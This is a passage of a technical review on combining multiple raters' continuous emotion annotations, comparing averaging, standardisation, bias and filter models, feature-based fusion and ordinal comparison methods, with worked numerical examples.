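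Finally, suppose all three raters overshoot, first taking the new level to be 0.9 and correcting themselves after two seconds. The mean of the aligned traces jumps to 0.88 before settling at 0.79. After standardising, every trace goes from −1.00 to 1.25 and then to 0.93. In both versions the overshoot is a sixth of the true step, and it would be the same with three hundred such raters. The three aligned traces correlate perfectly and are all wrong in the same place, which is the kind of error Booth and Narayanan warned about.

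### What standardising destroys

*SEWA DB* lists averaging after standardisation among the usual ways to build a reference label. For rater a, the standardised trace is

y′ₐ(t) = (yₐ(t) − mₐ) / sₐ

The effect of standardising depends on which ratings the mean mₐ and the standard deviation sₐ cover. If they cover only one recording, standardising removes both the real difference in level between a calm call and a quarrel and any difference in spread. Subtracting the mean alone removes only the difference in level.

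Quiet recordings cause another problem. If nothing happens, sₐ measures only the rater's unsteadiness, and dividing by it enlarges small tremors until they look like events. If the rating never changes, sₐ is zero and the formula fails. In one of Nirjhar and Chaspari's sessions, a rater's trace was flat from beginning to end.

Standardising over everything a rater has rated avoids both problems, but it assumes that raters received a comparable mix of recordings. Someone who rated mostly quarrels will have a high mean because of the recordings, and subtracting it would make those quarrels look ordinary. The method also requires enough ratings per person to estimate mₐ and sₐ, and online raters who judge one or two clips provide too few.

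Barros, Churamani and colleagues (2018), in *The OMG-Emotion Behavior Dataset*, standardised ratings of 567 video monologues so that raters whose scores started at different levels but moved similarly would count as similar. About five online raters per utterance each gave one value for arousal and one for valence. The paper describes the ratings as standardised "per utterance". Standardising within each utterance would set every utterance's average rating to zero and leave nothing to predict, so the team presumably standardised each rater's series of scores across utterances.

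### Correcting for who rated what

If everyone rates every recording, offsets do little harm, because they raise or lower every label by the same amount. They matter when different people rate different recordings. For example, suppose two equally intense clips should both be rated 2. Ann rates one point too high, Ben is accurate, and Cat rates one point too low. Ann and Ben rate the first clip 3 and 2, for a mean of 2.5. Ben and Cat rate the second clip 2 and 1, for a mean of 1.5.

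An additive correction describes rater a's rating of item i as

yₐᵢ = cᵢ + bₐ + eₐᵢ

where cᵢ is the item's level, bₐ is the rater's bias and the biases sum to zero. Least squares finds the values that fit all the ratings best. In the example, the first clip shows that Ann rates one point above Ben, and the second shows that Cat rates one point below him. The biases are therefore 1, 0 and −1, and both clips come out at 2. The correction works because Ben rated both clips. If no rater linked them, the ratings could not distinguish a generous pair of raters from an intense clip. Unlike standardising within a recording, this method keeps real differences in level, but it leaves differences of scale alone.

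Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *ReactionBench*, used the correction to check a plain mean. Their benchmark tests how well AI models can read people's reactions to videos. Eight raters scored the intensity of reactions from 0 to 3, at selected moments instead of continuously. They gave 14,894 ratings of 3,257 moments, with at least three raters for each moment. The ranking task uses 642 of these moments from 250 videos. For this task, removing rater bias did not change the order of moments in any video, and the models' scores stayed the same to four decimal places. Zhao and colleagues therefore report results for the plain mean.

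This supports using the raw mean to rank moments within a video, which is the benchmark's purpose, but it is weaker support for averaging in general. Where the same people rated every moment of a video, the correction subtracts the same amount from each moment's score and cannot change their order. More than half of the videos had only two moments to rank, and the team excluded videos whose moments differed by less than 0.25 points, so few close rankings remained. The check also does not test whether raw means can be used to compare the intensity of reactions in different videos.

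### Weighting raters by agreement

Barros and colleagues call the plain mean the maximum likelihood estimate, which is correct if raters' errors are independent, Gaussian and equally large. The last condition is doubtful when some raters are more careful than others. The Evaluator Weighted Estimator, which Barros and colleagues used for their labels, gives each rater a weight rₐ:

ŷ(t) = Σₐ rₐ yₐ(t) / Σₐ rₐ

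The weight rₐ is the Pearson correlation between rater a's ratings and the plain mean of everyone's ratings. A rater whose trace wanders at random correlates less with the mean and so has less influence.

When errors are independent, this adjustment goes in a sensible direction but is not the optimal size. The most precise weighted mean then weights each rater in proportion to 1/σₐ², where σₐ² is the variance of that rater's error. Suppose the signal has variance 1 and two raters have error variances of 1 and 4. The better rater should get four times the weight of the other, but their correlations with the true signal are 0.71 and 0.45, a ratio of only 1.6.

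With few raters, the weights also overstate how well each rater agrees with the others, because each trace is part of the mean it is compared with. Three traces of independent noise with equal variance would each have a correlation of 0.58 with the mean of the three.

Weighting also doesn't correct offsets or differences of scale, because Pearson correlation is unaffected by either. In the three-rater example, the aligned traces all get a weight of 1, so the result is the plain mean. For the unaligned traces, the weights are about 0.90 for A, 0.92 for B and 0.90 for C. B gets the highest weight despite halving the size of the change, because B has the middle lag. A is the quickest and has no error of scale or offset, but gets the lowest weight by a small margin.

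A worse problem arises when one rater notices something that the others miss. Suppose a six-second clip contains two brief events, so that the true signal is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. One rater marks both. The other two miss the second event, perhaps because it is a sarcastic remark, and give 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The rater who is right gets a weight of 0.85 and the other two get 0.94 each. The plain mean reduces the second event to 0.33, and the weighted mean reduces it to 0.31. The difference is small, but a rule that excludes the rater who agrees least would erase the event.

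The formula can fail when raters move in opposite directions. If two raters step from 0.2 to 0.8 while a third steps from 0.8 to 0.2, the third has a correlation of −1 with the mean. The negative weight inverts the third rater's trace, so it reinforces the majority, and the label runs from −0.4 to 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nirjhar and Chaspari show a session with this kind of disagreement, in which two raters' traces had opposite trends and a third was flat. They conclude that both the plain and the weighted mean might be unreliable there.

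The same weights can also be used to prepare traces for a plain mean. *AVEC 2016* (2016) describes how six raters' traces for the RECOLA calls were normalised with a technique based on the Evaluator Weighted Estimator, then averaged to produce the labels. Normalising significantly increased agreement, but an adjustment that draws on agreement could be expected to do so whether or not it brought the traces closer to the truth.

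Rater Aligned Annotation Weighting, from Stappen and colleagues, first aligns the traces and then weights them with the Evaluator Weighted Estimator. Aligning first keeps a careful rater from losing weight for responding late. But warping the traces to align them can also raise agreement by matching responses to different events, and the weights depend on that agreement.

The method has produced labels for public competitions. *Exploiting Diverse Feature for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes how the MuSe 2023 challenge used it to fuse three raters' traces of people undergoing a stressful test that includes a mock job interview. *A Physiologically-Adapted Gold Standard for Arousal during Stress* reports that, in an earlier release of these recordings, the average correlation between the three arousal raters was only 0.173, even after alignment. Three traces of equal variance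 that agree this little would each have a correlation of about 0.67 with their mean, not far above the 0.58 for pure noise, so the weights do little to separate good raters from bad ones.

In some of that study's tests, the researchers dropped the rater who agreed least and used the speaker's skin conductance, a physical sign of arousal, as the third trace. Average agreement rose to 0.230. The dropped rater may have been careless, or may have been judging how aroused the speakers seemed as they tried to hide their nerves, which skin conductance does not measure. We can't tell which from the agreement alone. Nirjhar and Chaspari add that researchers had mostly evaluated fusion methods that use only the traces by looking at the results.

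### An averaged label in practice

The MSP-Conversation labels are a 2026 example of a careful average, and Martinez-Lucas and colleagues took much of that care in collecting the ratings. They interviewed students and alumni of one Texas university and chose people who had lived in the United States for a long time, because perception of emotion depends on culture. Each new rater practised on nine SEMAINE conversations, and a researcher compared the results with those of trusted raters and discussed them. The 26 raters then judged parts of conversations in random order, in sets of ten, with one emotional quality per set and a break after at most an hour.

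The fusion consists only of the mean of six or more traces and the three-second shift. The team do not describe standardising the traces or correcting for rater bias. They propose weighting raters by how much each one's presence raises agreement, but their reported models use the processed traces, and they give no results for weighted labels.

Most of this fits the averaging argument. Training should reduce σ², and averaging six raters reduces its effect further. But training people to match earlier raters can teach them those raters' habits, which would increase ρ. Shifting every trace by the same three seconds leaves the differences in lag, so sudden changes become a series of steps in the average, as in the example above.

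Rater bias may matter more for this collection, because different groups of raters judged different parts. Suppose, for illustration, that raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 15 points on the scale from −100 to 100. The average offset of six raters would then have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the difference in average offset between two parts with entirely different raters would have a standard deviation of about 9. Arousal in the averaged traces has a standard deviation of only 12.9 points over the whole collection, so offsets of that size would account for a noticeable part of the differences between conversations. An additive correction could remove much of this bias. On average, each rater must have judged at least 200 of the 908 parts for each quality, which should be enough to estimate a bias.

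### Bias that depends on the previous rating

An additive correction assumes that a rater's bias is constant. Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues (2025), in *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition*, found that the bias changes with what the rater has just rated. Priming is the influence of one stimulus on the response to the next. They examined 890,851 ratings of short English sentences and 147,949 ratings of Mandarin ones, on scales from 1 to 7. They compared each rating with the mean of other people's ratings of the same sentence, then grouped the differences by the ratings the same person had given in the previous two minutes.

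People who had just given only high ratings rated the next sentence higher than others did, and people who had just given only low ratings rated it lower. For example, after valence ratings of 1, 1 and 2, the next rating was on average 0.69 points too low. After middling ratings there was almost no difference. The pattern held in both languages and for arousal, valence and dominance. Adaptation level theory would predict the opposite, since a moderate sentence should seem weak after several intense ones.

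Constant bias could explain part of this pattern. A person who always rates high will give high earlier ratings and a high current one, even if the earlier ratings do not influence the current one. The main comparison pools many raters, so it does not separate constant bias from priming. A cleaner test would compare the same person's ratings after intense and after mild sentences, using other people's ratings to identify which sentences were intense. Still, priming probably accounts for some of the effect, because the paper cites experiments with words and images in which a clearly emotional stimulus shifted judgments of an ambiguous one towards it.

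The team assume that averaging reduces the effect. This is reasonable for their data because each rater heard the sentences in a different random order. One person may rate a sentence after hearing an angry outburst and another may rate it after a joke, so their errors are close to independent and appear as disagreement between raters. Agreement on arousal, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.62 for sentences with little expected priming, 0.31 for those with the strongest downward priming and 0.35 for those with the strongest upward priming.

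Models nevertheless predicted the primed labels better. For arousal, the CCC was 0.78 for sentences with strong downward priming and 0.75 for those with strong upward priming, compared with 0.55 for sentences in the middle of the range, even though the team had matched the groups' distributions of ratings. The team suggests that this bias can make labels easier to predict because it pushes them towards the extremes, where models are more certain.

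Random order cannot offset the effect of earlier events within a continuously rated recording, because everyone who rates a conversation hears the same quarrel before the same apology. If the quarrel affects how people rate the apology, it will tend to shift all their traces in the same direction. That error is part of the ρσ² term, which adding raters cannot reduce. The evidence for this effect comes from separate sentences, so its size within a trace is unknown. Presenting recordings in random order, as for MSP-Conversation, varies only what raters heard before each recording began.

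## Second view: each rater's distortions can be modelled and removed

A rater who always responds late or never uses the top of the scale makes a consistent error, which can in principle be estimated and removed. Averaging only dilutes it. On this view, the construct is a hidden signal and each rater's trace is a distorted copy of it. With enough traces, a statistical model can estimate the signal and the distortions together.

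*Validation of image segmentation by estimating rater bias and variance*, which models rater bias in the regions that experts mark in images, notes that each rater's bias and variance would be easy to calculate if the true labels were known. Equally, if we knew the biases and variances, we could correct the ratings and combine them. Since we know neither, expectation-maximization (EM) starts with a guess at one, calculates the other from it, and repeats. Ramakrishna, Gupta and Narayanan (2020), in *Joint Multi-Dimensional Model for Global and Time-Series Annotations*, trace this use of EM to Dawid and Skene's 1979 work on raters who sort items into categories. In that model, each rater has a table of the probabilities of mistaking one category for another.

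### A rater as a filter

Gupta, Audhkhasi and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling multiple time series annotations as noisy distortions of the ground truth*, extended the approach to continuous ratings. The first part of their model predicts the hidden signal z from features of the recording, such as measurements of the face or voice:

z(t) = θ · x(t) + ε(t)

The second part turns z into rater a's trace:

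yₐ(t) = fₐ(0) z(t) + fₐ(1) z(t − 1) + … + fₐ(W − 1) z(t − W + 1) + bₐ + eₐ(t)

In the first equation, x(t) is the list of features at time t, θ holds their weights, and ε is the part of the construct that the features don't explain. In the second, fₐ is the rater's filter, made up of W numbers, bₐ is the rater's bias, and eₐ is random noise. Both ε and eₐ are Gaussian, with variances σ₀² and σₐ². Ramakrishna and colleagues omit bₐ when they restate the model, which has little effect if researchers first centre each rater's traces on zero.

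The filter makes each rating a weighted sum of the construct's present and recent values, so one set of numbers can describe several distortions. Suppose the true signal is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1:

| Filter | Distortion | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | Lag of two steps | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0, 0.5 | The same lag, half the scale | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
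| 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25 | Lag, half the scale and smoothing | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 1.5, −0.5 | Lag and overshoot | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.5, 1, 1, 1 |

The position of the large coefficients gives the lag, their spread gives the smoothing, and their sum gives the scale. A negative coefficient after a large positive one produces overshoot, which neither a time shift nor a change of scale can represent.

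However, the filter is the same at every moment, whereas Mariooryad and Busso found that each rater's lag changes between events. A rater who responds to half of all events after one second and to the other half after five would get a filter with two bumps of half height, and the model would predict two half-sized responses to every event. The filter also needs to be long enough to cover the lag. At 25 values a second, 50 coefficients cover just under two seconds, which is less than a typical lag. Because the filter is linear, it also cannot describe how a rater's responses are cut off at the ends of the scale.

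### Estimating the signal and the filters in turn

The version of EM that Ramakrishna and colleagues use for traces resembles Gupta and colleagues' procedure. It works as follows:

1. Start with random values for z.
2. Treat z as known. Regress it on the features to get θ, and regress each rater's trace on the present and recent values of z to get that rater's filter. What the regressions leave unexplained gives the noise variances.
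3. Treat θ and the filters as known. Find the z that best fits both the traces and the prediction from the features.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits, changes by less than 0.5%.

Step 3 keeps only the most likely values of z, a shortcut called hard EM. Standard EM would keep a full probability distribution for z. For half an hour of film at 25 values a second, z has 45,000 values, and their covariance matrix would have about two billion entries.

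Step 3 is easiest to follow when there is no lag, so that each filter is a single number gₐ, the rater's scale. The most likely value of z at one moment is then

ẑ = [ Σₐ gₐ(yₐ − bₐ)/σₐ² + θ·x/σ₀² ] / [ Σₐ gₐ²/σₐ² + 1/σ₀² ]

This is a weighted mean. Each rater contributes the corrected rating (yₐ − bₐ)/gₐ with weight gₐ²/σₐ², and the features contribute their prediction with weight 1/σ₀². Rater B from the earlier averaging example has a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.3, so the formula corrects B's rating of 0.7 to (0.7 − 0.3)/0.5, or 0.8. If B's raw ratings are as noisy as those of a rater with a scale of 1, B gets only a quarter of that rater's weight, because stretching B's trace doubles its errors. Standardising stretches the trace in the same way but doesn't lower B's weight to account for the larger errors.

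The formula Ramakrishna and colleagues give for step 3 leaves out the noise variances and weights every term equally, so it yields the most likely z only if those variances are equal. A careless rater still has less influence, because an erratic trace has little relation to z and so gets small filter coefficients, but this correction is incomplete.

Gupta and colleagues tested their model on recordings of a child interacting naturally with a psychologist, in which raters had continuously rated how confident they were that the child was smiling. They compared it with two simpler methods: taking the plain mean of the ratings at each moment, and averaging the ratings after correcting each rater's trace for a separate constant delay. The second comparison is more informative because the simpler method also corrects for lag. Any remaining difference could come from smoothing, scale or the use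 of features, and the design doesn't separate these. The true signal for a child's smile is also unknown, so a study of this kind can show that a model explains or predicts ratings better, but not that its estimate of z is closer to the truth.

### What the ratings leave undetermined

As in the simple model of one trace, doubling the truth and halving every rater's scale leaves the traces unchanged. Adding features to the model does not determine the scale, because the feature weights θ double along with the truth, and the features predict the doubled truth as well as they predicted the original.

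Hard EM makes the problem slightly worse. Halving z and θ while doubling every filter leaves the misfit to the traces unchanged but quarters the squared misfit to the features. Shrinking the estimated truth in this way therefore always improves the printed objective, so the final scale must depend partly on where the run started and when it stopped.

To get a definite answer, a researcher has to add a constraint, and each one assumes something the ratings cannot confirm:

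| Constraint | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The truth has mean 0 and variance 1 | Its absolute level and range don't matter |
| Raters' scales average 1 and their biases average 0 | The group as a whole neither exaggerates nor leans to one side |
| One chosen rater has scale 1 and bias 0 | That rater is right |
| Raters also judge some clips of known value | Someone knows those values, and people rate these clips as they rate the rest |

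The first constraint does not determine the sign of the true signal, because flipping the signs of the signal and all the filters fits the ratings equally well. Researchers usually set the sign by requiring most raters' ratings to rise and fall with the construct. The choice of scale matters for models scored on CCC, but not for studies that use Pearson correlation.

Relative scales, by contrast, can be estimated from the raters' traces. If the truth has variance 1 and errors are independent, the covariance between two aligned traces is the product of the two raters' scales. For raters A, B and C from the averaging example, whose scales are 1, 0.5 and 1.2, the covariances are 0.5 between A and B, 1.2 between A and C, and 0.6 between B and C. A's squared scale is then 0.5 × 1.2 / 0.6 = 1, so A's scale is 1. The same calculation gives scales of 0.5 for B and 1.2 for C. This requires at least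 three raters. With two, there is one covariance and two unknown scales, so without features or a further assumption, we cannot tell from the ratings which rater is more responsive.

The calculation depends heavily on raters' errors being independent given the truth, which Ramakrishna and colleagues explicitly list among their assumptions. Suppose that each rater's error has variance 0.5, and that A and B share a habit that adds 0.2 to the covariance between them. The calculation now gives A a scale of 1.18 instead of 1, and C a scale of 1.01 instead of 1.2. It puts A's error variance at 0.1 and C's at 0.91, although both are really 0.5. The model treats the shared habit as part of the truth, so it gives C less weight for lacking it.

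A similar ambiguity applies to every distortion that all raters share. If everyone overshoots by the same amount, raters who faithfully copy a truth that itself overshoots would explain the traces just as well. Only the features can separate the two explanations, and only if they follow the construct closely. They are most useful for the common lag. If a laugh appears in the audio features three seconds before every trace rises, a truth that rises with the laugh is easier to predict from those features, so the model attributes the three-second delay to the filters. Like estimating lag by mutual information, this assumes that the features change when the construct does.

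### Rating several qualities at once

People often rate more than one quality of the same recording, and they may not keep the qualities apart. A rater might call an excited speaker more pleasant simply because the speaker is excited. The extended model from Ramakrishna and colleagues allows for this by making each rating depend on all the true qualities. For two qualities and a single overall rating of each, a rater's habits form a table of four numbers:

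rated valence = F₁₁ · true valence + F₁₂ · true arousal + noise

rated arousal = F₂₁ · true valence + F₂₂ · true arousal + noise

If F₁₂ is 0.3, the valence rating partly reflects the speaker's arousal. For traces, each of the four numbers becomes a filter, so with 50 coefficients per filter, each rater has 200 coefficients to estimate. The model grew out of *An expectation maximization approach to joint modeling of multidimensional ratings* (Ramakrishna, Gupta and colleagues, 2016), which dealt with ratings of expressivity, naturalness, pronunciation and engagement in children with autism. The earlier model let a rater's random errors be correlated across qualities, but could not represent one quality affecting the rating of another.

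Ramakrishna and colleagues compared the joint model with a version that handles each quality separately, and the results were mixed. For traces, the separate version is Gupta and colleagues' model. When online workers rated news headlines, the joint model came closer to trained raters' scores for anger, disgust, fear, joy and sadness, but did worse for surprise and valence. For half-hour segments of twelve Academy Award-winning films, each with traces from six raters, it estimated arousal much better and valence worse. Neither version was consistently better on colours of known brightness and saturation. The joint model's advantage was most consistent on artificial data that followed its own equations.

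These tests also lack a comparison with a plain mean, which a researcher choosing a fusion method would want most. And they gave the models help that would be missing in ordinary use. For the traces, the team ran each model from 20 random starting points and chose the run whose estimate best matched the reference on a separate set of recordings. They chose the filter width in the same way. A researcher who needs fusion has no such reference. Because the team matched by CCC, the reference also helped to choose the scale, which the traces cannot determine. For the films, the reference was a single expert's trace, with whatever lag and bias that expert had.

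In the joint model, besides doubling the truth, one can replace true valence and arousal with any two independent mixtures of them and get the same fit by adjusting each rater's table to compensate. Swapping the two qualities, for example, fits equally well, and Ramakrishna and colleagues corrected such swaps by hand. In one artificial test, every number in every rater's table was close to 1, but the model estimated them all at about 0.5. The researchers call this accurate up to a scaling term and attribute it to lack of identifiability. If all four numbers were exactly 1, both ratings would also measure only the sum of the two qualities, so they would contain no information about how to divide it.

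### Biases that drift

A fixed filter and a constant offset cannot describe a rater whose standard slips over ten minutes. Nicolaou, Pavlovic and Pantic (2014), in *Dynamic Probabilistic CCA for Analysis of Affective Behavior*, allow for this by giving every rater a second hidden signal. Their method builds on canonical correlation analysis, the technique that canonical time warping uses to find strongly correlated combinations of two series. The probabilistic version assumes that the series correlate because they have a common hidden cause. For one-dimensional traces, the model is

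yₐ(t) = wₐ z(t) + vₐ pₐ(t) + eₐ(t)

z(t) = α z(t − 1) + noise

pₐ(t) = αₐ pₐ(t − 1) + noise

The signal z is common to all raters, and pₐ is private to rater a. Each depends on its own previous value, so both can change gradually. If rater a's standard rose slowly, the change would appear in pₐ, not in z.

Without the dependence on previous values, the private signal of a one-dimensional trace would be indistinguishable from noise, since both would be random numbers that belong to one rater and vary from moment to moment. The dependence lets the model assign slow departures from the group to pₐ and quick jitter to eₐ.

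A further version of the model adds time warping, alternating between estimating the hidden signals and realigning the raters. From the second round on, it aligns each rater's estimate of z instead of the raw trace. This should reduce the risk of mistaking an offset for a delay, because those estimates exclude much of the rater's private bias. The first round has no such estimates and must align the raw traces, so it can still introduce a false delay.

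Nicolaou and colleagues show that the model can isolate a trace unrelated to the recording. When they added an artificial sine wave as a sixth trace alongside five real traces of valence, the model put it into the private signal of its supposed rater, and the common signal was unaffected. But the model separates movements only by whether other raters share them. If one rater notices a sarcastic remark that four others miss, the response to it will also tend to end up in that rater's private signal.

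Nicolaou and colleagues justify treating variation specific to one rater as a nuisance partly by Aumann's agreement theorem. Under this theorem, two rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions must reach the same conclusion. Nicolaou and colleagues infer that, with bias and delay removed, all raters should point to the same underlying signal. But raters don't meet the theorem's conditions, because they work alone, never learn each other's conclusions and may come to the recording with quite different expectations. The model therefore assumes that there is a single signal to recover, and people who want to preserve disagreement reject this assumption.

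More recent work on drifting errors comes from outside emotion research. *Learning under temporal label noise* (2025) considers sequences in which each moment has a category, such as whether a person is active, and the reliability of the recorded labels can improve, worsen or vary periodically. The paper uses a noise function to give the probability of each kind of mislabelling at each moment, and estimates this function from the data while training a classifier. It reports that methods assuming constant noise consistently do worse on such data.

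The argument also applies to continuous traces, but the method is harder to apply to them. Raters tire, and they need time to settle at the start of a piece of music, so the size of their errors probably varies over time. But a continuous rating can be wrong by any amount in either direction, and letting the errors vary over time makes the identifiability problem worse. If each rater can have any offset at any moment, the offsets alone can reproduce every trace, so a true signal of zero throughout fits perfectly. A model of changing errors therefore has to limit how they change, either by making them smooth, as Nicolaou and colleagues do, or by assuming that they follow the same course in many recordings.

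### Whether features should shape the label

In Gupta and colleagues' model, features of the recording influence the label itself. *SEWA DB* also uses such features, to label a database of over 2,000 minutes of video of 398 people from six cultures, who watched advertisements and discussed them in video calls. Canonical time warping finds a space in which the raters' traces correlate with features of the sound and picture, and the labels for valence, arousal and liking come from that space.

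Nicolaou and colleagues give the main argument for this. They write that features can be considered "the only objective reference" when ratings are subjective and nobody knows the truth. In a supporting test, they mixed six traces of one recording with a set of traces of a different recording. The traces of the second recording agreed with one another more closely than the six did, so a rule that kept the group with the highest agreement would have kept the wrong group. When they added facial measurements from the first recording, the model grouped these with the six traces of that recording.

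This is a good demonstration, but an easy case. The intruding traces were ratings of a different video, so there was no reason for their movements to match the face. If two groups of raters watch the same video, and one responds to the words while the other responds to the facial expression, the facial measurements will favour the second group whether or not it is right.

The broader evidence from Nicolaou and colleagues is harder to interpret. They used over 40 SEMAINE sessions with six people, and trained a program to predict the label each fusion method produced from 20 tracked points on the face. Labels made by plain averaging were the hardest to predict. Modelling each rater's noise helped, and adding private signals helped more. Combining these with time warping and gradual change gave the best result among methods that built the label from the ratings alone. Using voice features as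 well to build the label improved the predictions further.

However, each method in this comparison was scored against its own label, as in the tests of reaction lag on the same collection. A label can become easier to predict because it is closer to the truth, because it is smoother, or because the method has removed whatever the face doesn't show. Nicolaou and colleagues also aligned each prediction with the label in time before calculating the correlation, which could further raise the scores of flexible methods. They sensibly built the labels from the voice and tested them on the face, so that the same features were not used for both. But the separation is incomplete, because some of the tracked points are on the mouth and chin, which move when a person talks, and the voice features include loudness. A label that partly recorded who was talking would do well on this test even if it contained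 no information about emotion.

Booth and Narayanan object to the whole approach of fusion with features. They say it inverts the usual problem of machine learning. Researchers normally fix the labels and look for a relation between features and labels, but here they assume the relation and look for labels that fit it. If the features don't contain enough information about the construct, the resulting labels can be easy for machines to learn but misrepresent what people perceived. High scores will then give the false impression that the machines have learned to recognise the construct. They say this danger is serious when stress is predicted from physiological signals, for example.

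For example, suppose three raters each give a quietly spoken threat an arousal of 0.8, while a formula based on loudness predicts 0.2. If the raters have no bias and a scale of 1, and all terms have equal weight, the estimate in step 3 of the procedure above is the mean of the three ratings and the prediction. The label becomes 0.65, and the formula's prediction error falls from 0.6 to 0.45. The error falls because the label has moved away from the rating all three raters gave and towards the prediction, although the formula is no better than before.

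Still, features could be worth having, because the prediction enters the equation like a fourth rater, and its errors may differ from those of the other three. In the earlier table, the mean of three raters whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 had an error variance of 0.67, and the floor was 0.50 however many raters were added. Adding one prediction from features, with the same error variance as a single rater but independent of the raters' errors, would lower the variance to 0.40, below that floor, if the weights were right.

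Features may not be able to play this part in Gupta and colleagues' model, because θ is learned from the same traces that it helps to correct. If every rater overrates loud speech, θ will include that bias and the prediction will repeat it. The case for using features is much stronger for timing than for level. A laugh begins at the same point in the recording however late the raters respond, but the model can learn only from the raters how much arousal the laugh should count for. A cautious researcher could therefore use features to estimate lag and leave them out when combining the values, which would keep most of the information that features provide independently of the raters.

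Physiological signals come from the speaker's body and don't depend on the raters, but they can reflect states that the raters can't see. Skin conductance, for example, can reflect nervousness that a composed speaker hides. In *A Physiologically-Adapted Gold Standard for Arousal during Stress*, Baird and colleagues fused such signals directly with the arousal traces, treating skin conductance as another trace without modelling how it relates to arousal. The combined signal may be a better target than either source alone for research on stress, but for research on how people perceive each other, it adds information that no rater could have seen.

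Including physiological data in the label also removes a possible check on it. Booth and Narayanan cite an earlier study of arousal that supported its reference labels by showing that they corresponded to measures derived from skin conductance. They think such evidence has limits outside well-controlled settings, but it at least comes from a source that the raters did not influence. Once skin conductance is part of the label, some correlation between the two is guaranteed, so that correlation is no longer evidence that the raters were right.

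## Third view: raters are reliable about order, not about values

Models of rater distortion start from a rater's values and correct them. On the third view, researchers should instead collect directions of change and comparisons, and work out the numbers afterwards.

### The case for order

Metallinou and Narayanan suggested that raters whose traces rise and fall together at different heights each have their own internal scale. Standardising the traces or modelling each rater's scale and bias would correct for such differences if each scale stayed fixed. Booth and Narayanan make the stronger claim that one person's scale changes, which no constant correction can fix. They cite evidence that raters mark changes accurately but give the same or similar moments different values at different points in a recording.

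Booth, Mundnich and Narayanan, in *A Novel Method for Human Bias Correction of Continuous-time Annotations*, illustrate the difference with silly faces. Most people can say which of two faces is sillier, but rating a face's silliness from 0 to 1 is hard because silliness has no intuitive scale. To rate consistently, a person has to remember what 0.6 meant five minutes ago, which isn't necessary when comparing two faces they can see.

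Yannakakis and colleagues review the evidence for this view. In one series of psychological studies, people reported the intensity of emotions either as numbers or by graded pair comparison, in which they said which of two cases was more intense and by how much. Scales built from the comparisons had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.98, against 0.82 to 0.87 for the numbers. This is good evidence for collecting comparisons but weaker evidence that only order matters, because the participants also judged the size of each difference. Each case was probably also compared several times, so some of the higher reliability may come from having more judgments.

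The evidence from traces is less one-sided. Yannakakis and colleagues reproduce agreement figures (Cronbach's alpha) for the SEMAINE conversations:

| Quality | Average level | Average rise | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Valence | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Activation | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Power | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Expectation | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The low figures for rises and falls are a problem for the interval reading, because raters disagreed about how large the changes were. But for every quality, raters agreed on a recording's average level at least as well as on the size of its changes. This is compatible with the ordinal view, which relies on the direction of a change and not its size. However, a label that keeps only the direction of changes would discard the differences in level between recordings, and for valence, raters agreed best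 on those differences.

Other evidence comes from RankTrace, the rating tool without fixed ends. As *The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset* (2021) explains, raters using it can always go higher or lower than before, so they need not guess how much of the scale to save for later. In a study that Yannakakis and colleagues describe, players of a horror game used the tool to rate their own tension, and changes in the traces predicted their skin conductance better than average values did. In another study, a model trained on the slope of arousal traces from some games predicted arousal in a game it had not seen, while a model trained on average values did no better than the baseline. However, the tool favours this result because, as Melhart and colleagues point out, unbounded traces do not share a scale, which makes their absolute values hard to use.

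Comparing AffectRank with FeelTrace is a fairer test of absolute values, because FeelTrace has a bounded scale. AffectRank has eight buttons for marking changes in arousal, valence or both. Raters agreed with one another more when using AffectRank than when using FeelTrace, even when the researchers processed the FeelTrace ratings as ordinal data. This suggests that asking raters for changes directly works better than extracting them from a trace.

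### When raters disagree about direction

People may disagree even about direction if what they are rating is abstract enough. In *The Ordinal Annotation Game*, Pinitas (2026) compared ratings of simple stimuli with ratings of engagement. Twenty people rated colour intensity and sound pitch, and five of them also rated how engaging video game clips were. All of them used a mouse wheel and an unbounded scale. Pinitas rescaled each trace to its own range, divided it into overlapping three-second windows, and labelled each window as rising, falling or unchanged, using the same threshold throughout. The consensus for each window was the most common label across raters.

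Raters whose labels changed more often agreed more with the consensus on colour and pitch (slopes of 0.63 and 0.57), but less on engagement (slope of about −0.98). Pinitas concludes that these raters are tracking something everyone can see when they rate colour, but following private criteria when they rate engagement.

That explanation is plausible, but another is hard to rule out. If five people mark changes in engagement at different moments, the most common label will often be "unchanged", and anyone who marks a change will automatically disagree with it. Pinitas argues that the colour and pitch tasks control for this because the processing was identical. That holds only if those stimuli changed about as often as engagement seemed to, and Pinitas acknowledges that the stimuli differed in complexity. The slopes also don't show how often raters agreed overall. The study is best read as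 a warning against assuming that raters who can order colours reliably can do the same for engagement or emotion.

### Asking which of two frames is closer to a third

Mundnich and colleagues dropped live rating altogether. They tested their method on two videos of a green screen whose intensity changed over time:

1. They took one frame per second, which gave 267 frames for the first video and 178 for the second.
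2. They drew three frames at random and showed one as the reference. An online worker chose which of the other two was closer to it in shade.
3. They pooled the answers of all the workers, 170 for the first video and 153 for the second.
4. An algorithm placed the frames on a line so that the distances between them fitted the answers as well as possible. Read in time order, the positions form the reference label.

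The third step is the whole of fusion. No question went to more than one worker, so there were no competing answers to average. The fourth step is called ordinal embedding, and it needs a model of how people make mistakes. Let dᵢⱼ be the distance on the line between the reference frame i and option j, and dᵢₖ the distance to option k. The probability that the worker chooses j is

P(j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−σ(dᵢₖ² − dᵢⱼ²)))

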